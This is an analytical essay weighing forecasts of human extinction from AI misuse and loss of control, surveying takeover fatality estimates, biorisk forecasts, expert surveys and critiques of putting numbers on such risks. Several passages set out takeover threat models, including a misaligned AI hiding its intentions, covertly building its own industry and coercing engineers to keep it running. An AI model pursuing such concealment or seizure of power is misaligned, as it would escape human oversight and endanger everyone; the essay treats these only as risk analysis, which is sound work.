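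An AI that took control might not kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, roughly estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, the chance of literal human extinction would be about 25%, and on average about half of the people then alive would die. He warns that the notes are quick and very speculative.

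Greenblatt expects most of the extinction risk to come from neglect. AIs that expanded their industry without limit would destroy the conditions people need to live, and he gives this about a 15% chance of ending in extinction. He adds about 5% for deaths during the takeover itself and 4% for AIs that actively want people dead. The total isn't higher because he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore save them. One reader of the notes accepted this reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care at all at no more than 10% to 15%, which would make extinction far more likely.

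Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that an AI takeover would cause human extinction, so a 10% risk of extinction by this route requires a 40% chance of takeover (0.4 × 0.25). Even then, the risk within a decade would be below 10%, because his estimate includes any extinction that a takeover causes within the following 300 years.

### Whether an AI could do without people

All of this assumes an AI that can run the world without human workers. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has described a conflict with a powerful AI as at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying in the same second. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that this would also doom the AI, because it would still need people to keep it running. Its chips, for example, last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, and much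 of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced engineers.

An AI might learn to do all of this itself. But to be sure it could, it would have to practise, and an AI making its own chips and running its own power grid would be much easier to notice than one merely hiding its intentions. It could instead force or persuade the right engineers to keep working, but then it would have to keep them alive and gain the cooperation of many people in many countries.

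This is a good argument that an AI with long-term plans wouldn't suddenly massacre humanity. It doesn't apply to a human attacker, who doesn't need the chip factories, or to an AI that is indifferent to its own survival, including one that a person has told to destroy humanity. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could commit murder-suicide, but worries about this less than about an AI killing for power.

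How long AI's need for humans protects people depends on when AI could manage without them. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence" and thinks it plausible within 5 to 10 years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she describes AI systems with their own factories, mines and robots, which could maintain themselves and keep growing even if a plague killed everyone. According to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee expects this to take 50 years or longer, partly because robots and self-driving cars have improved more slowly than people predicted.

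If Lee is right, an AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason not to kill everyone within Hubinger's ten years. But if self-sufficient AI arrived in 2031, the near end of Cotra's range, about half of that period would remain. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think an AI's dependence on people could only be temporary. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people would slow a superintelligence down at almost any task. That is compatible with the AI Impacts essay, which is about the period before an AI has replaced the human workers it depends on.

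Detection may be harder than the essay suggests, though. In its scenario, an AI has to build its own industry in secret. But companies are already trying to automate factories, mines and power stations for profit, so people might openly build most of what a self-sufficient AI needs without suspecting anything.

### Collapse and later extinction

An attack that doesn't kill everyone could still lead to extinction later. It might cause a collapse, in which governments, trade and industry stop working over most of the world. People can survive a collapse, and their descendants may rebuild, but the RAND team warned that a small surviving population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". They also pointed out that an attacker might use several methods together.

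ÓhÉigeartaigh considers such combinations more plausible than extinction from a single cause. Several past mass extinctions seem to have involved more than one stress, sometimes over thousands of years. Modern cities depend on long supply chains and would quickly become uninhabitable without power and food deliveries. A world recovering from a nuclear war might also be unable to divert an asteroid it could otherwise have stopped.

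Natural hazards alone would probably not wipe out the survivors soon. Researchers estimate from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. At that upper limit, the risk over 10,000 years would be about 1.1%. For most of that history, our ancestors lived in small groups without industry, as the survivors of a collapse might have to.

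The estimate may still be too reassuring. Survivors of an engineered disease might lack the survival skills and undamaged environment that hunter-gatherers had, and might still face the disease or whoever released it. If these problems made the annual risk of extinction a thousand times the natural limit, the chance of extinction would be about 11% over a century, but only about 1.1% over the first ten years. Even if their numbers grew by 1% a year, which is fast for a population without modern medicine, 4,000 survivors would take nearly 1,500 years to reach 8 billion again.

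Collapse therefore adds much more to the long-term risk of extinction than to the risk within a decade. Noah Smith offhandedly estimated a 10% chance that AI-enabled bioterrorism would bring down civilisation, without giving a timeframe. If one collapse in ten eventually led to extinction, this would contribute a 1% risk of extinction. It would contribute 10% only if every collapse led to extinction.

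## What forecasters estimate, and whether the numbers can bear the conclusion

Noah Smith's 10% was an offhand guess, but several research groups have asked specialists and practised forecasters for probabilities. In the large studies, the groups don't seem to have asked for the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, which is the figure the extinction argument depends on. They asked about milder events or longer periods, and often both.

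### From epidemics to extinction

For the misuse version, the most useful forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments on world politics, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people.

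The median specialist gave 0.3%. The institute then asked how this would change if language models gained various abilities. The median rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other abilities raised it by similar amounts, and the generalists gave similar answers. Most participants didn't expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

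The specialists might not give 1.5% as their estimate for the world as it now is. They were imagining models that improved years sooner than expected, and may have assumed other surprises along with that one. They also hadn't seen the 2025 laboratory trial, in which models gave novices no clear advantage. But models have improved a lot since o3, so the right figure could be higher or lower.

The specialists also estimated an annual risk of 1.25% in a world where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These protections included keeping the weights of frontier models private. These are demanding assumptions, since strong open-weight models are already public and compulsory screening across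 the American market is unlikely before 2028.

The table turns these annual figures into ten-year figures, assuming the same hazard every year. The last column divides 10% by the ten-year chance.

| What the specialists assumed | Annual risk of the epidemic | Chance over ten years | Share that would have to end in extinction to give 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (baseline) | 0.3% | 3.0% | Not possible |
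| Half of non-experts can make influenza; safeguards and screening in place | 0.4% | 3.9% | Not possible |
| Half of non-experts can make influenza; no new measures | 1.25% | 11.8% | 85% |
| Models match the best virology team | 1.5% | 14.0% | 71% |

At 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is 1 − 0.985^10, or about 14%. About 71% of these epidemics would have to kill everyone for this route alone to give a 10% risk of extinction. At the baseline rate, the risk would be only 3% even if every such epidemic killed everyone.

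An epidemic that just met the institute's threshold would kill one person in 80,000, and COVID-19 killed many times that number. A disease designed to kill might do far worse, but 71% is a remarkably large share for an event with such a low threshold.

Older forecasts suggest a more reasonable share. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran from June to October 2022, had 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier tournaments. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports their forecasts about engineered diseases. The biorisk experts put the chance that such a disease kills more than 1% of humanity within five years at 10.25%, and the chance that one causes extinction by 2100 at about 1%. The superforecasters' medians were 4% and about 0.01%. Extinction here includes any fall in population to below 5,000.

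The biorisk experts' median forecasts imply that about one in ten diseases that killed 1% of humanity would go on to cause extinction, and the superforecasters' imply about one in 400. These ratios are crude because they divide one median by another, and only seven biorisk experts answered the final question about extinction. If we assume, very pessimistically, that every epidemic with 100,000 deaths would go on to kill at least 1% of humanity, or 80 million people, the 14% implies an extinction risk of about 1.4% on the experts' figures and 0.04% on the superforecasters'.

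Other forecasts of biological disasters give similar percentages for events that could be much milder. In late 2025, the consensus on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 7% chance that bioengineering causes a "biological event of high consequence" before 2030, or about 1.7% a year. An epidemic among animals or crops would count, so the event might not kill anyone.

### What the calculation leaves out

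The specialists forecast the risk for a single year, 2028, and the calculation assumes that it stays the same for a decade. The risk will rise if models keep improving faster than defences. If the annual risk started at 1.5% and doubled every two years, it would reach about 34% in the tenth year, and the chance of at least one epidemic over the decade would be about 72%. Only about one in seven such epidemics would then have to end in extinction for the risk of extinction to reach 10%.

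No forecaster gave those numbers, and the risk could also fall as governments and companies build better defences. But the example shows how much the result depends on what happens after 2028. Better models might also make each attack deadlier, because a model that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist would change what kind of disease an attacker could make, as well as how many people could make one.

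The calculation also leaves out loss of control, which is a more serious omission. The specialists estimated how language models would change the risk of an epidemic, but an AI system that took power might not use disease at all. Someone could accept the whole calculation, put the risk from misuse at 1%, and add 9% for loss of control to reach 10%. Most of that estimate would then come from beliefs about the goals of future AI systems, which virology scores don't measure.

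### Forecasts of mass death

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) is the newest large set of forecasts, and it covers every way AI might directly cause a global disaster, including loss of control. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered its questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. For each of two scenarios, the experts estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

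| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The last figure in the table is a 10% chance of a disaster by 2100 that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, which could leave 7.2 billion people alive. It applies only if progress is rapid. Hubinger's period ends in 2036, and if the risk under rapid progress grows steadily between 2030 and 2050, it would be about 2% by 2036. Extinction has to be less likely than that, because any disaster that killed everyone within five years would also meet the threshold.

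The panel seems to think rapid progress is unlikely. In forecasts from April and May, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. This means an AI system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does agree by then, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Someone who expects such systems within a few years could accept the panel's figures for rapid progress and still be more worried than the panel.

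Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In one survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts in a 2025 survey gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026.

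But forecasters can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about how many people it will kill. Most of the panel expects AI to do serious harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The experts' figure falls to between 1% and 5% for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

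The definition of catastrophe matters just as much in Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts. Assuming no new measures against AI risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 21% from weapons and cyberattacks. Both figures fell to 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. These are averages, whereas most of the other studies give medians.

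These are the highest short-term figures in any of the studies, and the most likely to be mistaken for support for a 10% risk of extinction. But $100 billion of damage is enough to count as a catastrophe, and so are some outcomes with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. The experts gave a 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false or misleading information, which is very unlikely to kill everyone.

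Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments in which a disaster had to kill about 800 million people to count. The tournament forecasts for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, so the 21.5% is between 60 and 2,000 times as high. Different respondents may explain part of the gap, but a disaster that kills a million people by 2030 is also much easier to imagine than one that kills 800 million. The 24 risks can't simply be added together, because one disaster could count under several of them.

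### Forecasts of extinction and disempowerment

Most surveys that ask about extinction combine it with other outcomes and look ahead to 2100 or further. The 2022 tournament asked about extinction alone. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The groups had months to argue and were offered money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds.

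The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, and published the outcome in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group, all of them specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity stays tiny or extremely poor for at least a million years. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The groups also estimated the chance that more than 60% of humanity dies within some five-year period before 2100, which the concerned group put at 32% and the sceptics at 1%. Their estimates therefore differed by a factor of about 30 for deaths on that scale and about 170 for existential catastrophe, which suggests that the sceptics especially doubted that such deaths would lead to existential catastrophe.

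In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gives perhaps the best-known 10% estimate, a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years. Spread evenly, that would be about 1% per decade, and his estimate of one in thirty for engineered pandemics would be about 0.34%. An even spread is probably wrong for AI, since the risk depends on when very powerful systems arrive. But his figures also include futures in which people survive, so neither supports a 10% risk of extinction by 2036.

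In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 were asked a general question about the chance of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that, when asked to assume that AI can outperform people at every task, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. So 10% is not a fringe answer among AI researchers, although both questions were broader than Hubinger's claim.

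People who work on AI safety give higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees to estimate the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, without limiting the question to AI. The median was 25% among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers. The table lists these estimates from lowest to highest.

| Who | Outcome (caused by AI unless stated) | Period | Estimate |
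|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 22-person study | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | About 100 years | 10% |
| Concerned group in the 22-person study | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |
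| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | By 2100 | 25% |

If the hazard were constant, the safety leaders' 25% would be about 3.8% over ten years. They would reject that conversion, since their median date for AI that can do more than 90% of jobs is 2033 and they presumably expect much of the danger soon afterwards. But their figure also includes disempowerment and causes other than AI. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought a permanent loss of power quite likely. If all of the 25% came from AI takeovers, and a quarter of those takeovers led to extinction, which is Greenblatt's rough estimate, the extinction risk would be about 6%.

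The choice of respondents affects such results. People who expect disaster are more likely to make a career of preventing it, and to attend a summit about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the researchers' question to the audience at a Harvard event before the discussion began. Their median was about 50%, ten times the researchers'. The change in wording and two more years of AI progress may account for some of the difference, but most of it is probably due to who chose to come.

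In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the same question the researchers were asked. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The models probably learned their answers from what people have written, including these surveys, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

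### How the total divides between misuse and loss of control

The argument from attack and defence relies most on misuse, so a 10% estimate of the total risk supports it only if a substantial share of that risk comes from misuse. Estimates of that share range from about half to almost nothing.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* gives the highest estimate, 12%, divided equally between loss of control and other routes. The essay starts from 2023 forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Users gave a 38% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% in any five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if it did. Multiplying these gives about a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe. The essay divides this by a 65% chance that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and gets a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe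 if it arrives by then.

It then uses its authors' judgement to divide the 26% risk of catastrophe by cause and to estimate how often humanity would recover. Disasters without a loss of control make up 16.9 percentage points, and humanity would recover from nearly two-thirds of them, which leaves a 6% risk of existential catastrophe. Loss of control makes up only 9.1 points, but the existential risk from it is almost as high, at 5.7%, because humanity would recover in little more than a third of those cases.

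The essay's inputs are, by its own account, best guesses that nobody has tested thoroughly. Its starting figure of 26% also looks high now, because the institute's 2026 panel put the chance of a similar AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% even if progress is rapid. Replacing 26% with 10% and changing nothing else would lower the essay's estimate of existential risk to about 4.5%, including 2.3 points from misuse and other routes that don't involve a loss of control.

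Other estimates give biology much less weight. Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI at three times the risk from engineered pandemics, and his pandemic figure includes pandemics that have nothing to do with AI. The tournament's superforecasters thought AI was over 30 times as likely as an engineered disease to cause extinction. Williams reports that every group in the tournament ranked biology below both AI and nuclear war as a cause of extinction. When Kauk asked the language models for the most likely main cause, 88% of their answers were loss of control and almost none were malicious use. If the models' answers do reflect what people write, most people who write about extinction from AI have had loss of control in mind.

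These comparisons are limited because their categories overlap. If an AI system used disease to take power, most of these surveys would count that as an AI risk rather than a biological one.

### Whether there is any basis for the numbers

Some critics reject such estimates altogether. In September, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill criticised technologists for spreading fear with figures like Hubinger's. He had already argued against AI "doomerism" in a 2023 talk, *Intelligence is not Enough*, which set the theoretical risks against practical experience. Gold (2026) agreed in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, arguing that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID-19 at least had earlier outbreaks to compare it with. Yet when Anthropic's head of alignment research says "10%", most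 people assume that an expert has worked it out from evidence.

Gold also points out that Hubinger graduated from college only in 2019. This objection is weaker than the main one and fits badly with it, because if there is no evidence for estimating the probability, forty years of experience wouldn't supply it. Gold objects only to people attaching a made-up probability, not to their warning about AI or explaining how things could go wrong.

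The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more systematically that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail here. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but human extinction by AI has no close precedent. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates small impacts to large ones, but no comparable theory covers AI. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". When Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament forecasters' written reasons, they found ordinary speculation about superintelligence and no quantitative models.

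One argument against relying on a forecaster's track record is that no track record could show that someone is reliable about probabilities this small. Imagine that two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and both report it, except that the second never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The first is plainly better, but you would have to compare about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of seeing this in their scores. A person who overestimates rare disasters ten-thousandfold can therefore have an excellent record.

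The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress. The results therefore give no reason to prefer either the experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk from AI or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

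Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. Besides the selection of worried people, they point to a scoring rule that imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens. This gives an unsure forecaster good reason to choose a higher number. But selection could also lower the estimates if researchers who fear AI leave the field.

Their criticism is much stronger for the estimated share of attacks that would kill everyone than for the epidemic forecasts. Epidemics, laboratory accidents and attempted attacks have all happened, so a forecast for 2028 can start from past cases, even if they are a poor guide. Forecasters have no past cases from which to estimate the share of attacks that would kill everyone. That share is also the number that matters most, because it has to be about 71% for the epidemic forecasts to give a 10% risk of extinction.

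Probabilities built from theory are very sensitive to their assumptions. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) sorts the ways humanity might survive AI and uses them to roughly estimate p(doom). To illustrate with invented numbers, if there are four ways to survive, and each has a 50% chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the risk is about 6%. If each chance of failure is 70%, the risk is about 24%. This method also assumes disaster unless one of the ways to survive works, whereas the argument from attack and defence has to show that each step towards disaster happens.

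Estimates also depend on how forecasters handle uncertainty. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and argues that averages mislead when someone is unsure of a probability by several orders of magnitude. For example, in the last step of the extinction argument, suppose a person thinks the share of epidemics that would kill everyone is equally likely to be 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. The average is 2.8%, but nearly all of it comes from the 10% case, and the other three values are 1% or less. Multiplied by the 14% chance of an epidemic, the average gives a risk of extinction of about 0.4%.

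### Deciding without a reliable probability

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that nobody can avoid making such estimates. Hickman points out that they call the risk "negligible", which is a vaguer forecast. A government acts as if the risk were small when it does nothing and large when it bans a technology. Stating the number at least lets other people see the assumption and dispute it.

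Hickman's example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In the weeks before it, newspapers and magazines published confident, contradictory articles. Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2022 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. The numbers were easier to use than the articles because people could see them change.

The example supports forecasting in general more than it supports forecasts of extinction. Countries have invaded their neighbours many times, troops were visibly gathering at the border, and forecasters learned within months whether they were right. None of that is true of human extinction. But Hickman is right that the lack of evidence doesn't favour low numbers. A critic who rejects 10% because the risk is unknowable has no better grounds for one in a million.

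Many decisions don't depend much on which forecasters are right. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from engineered disease by 2100 at about 0.01%, which amounts to 800,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive now. The biorisk experts' estimate of 1% amounts to 80 million. Even on the lower estimate, a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save 80,000 lives on average, not counting those saved by preventing smaller epidemics. DNA screening and stockpiles of masks are cheap enough to be worthwhile on either estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept this reasoning, since they want policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

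The probability matters far more for restrictive measures, such as halting frontier model development or banning open-weight models. These would deprive people of a great deal, perhaps including new medicines and better defences. A government might accept those losses to avoid a 10% chance of extinction within a decade but not a 0.01% chance by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that imposes such measures owes the public an explanation that a reasonable sceptic could accept, and a survey median doesn't provide one.

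Hickman suggests asking people what would change their estimate, and by how much. She imagines an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. Someone who had put the risk of extinction at one in a million might raise it to one in a thousand, while someone already at 10% might raise it only to 10.2%, because they had expected such attacks. The same question would also distinguish between two people who both say 10%, one because of engineered disease and the other because of self-improving AI. A laboratory trial in which new models clearly helped novices should raise the first person's estimate much more than the second's.
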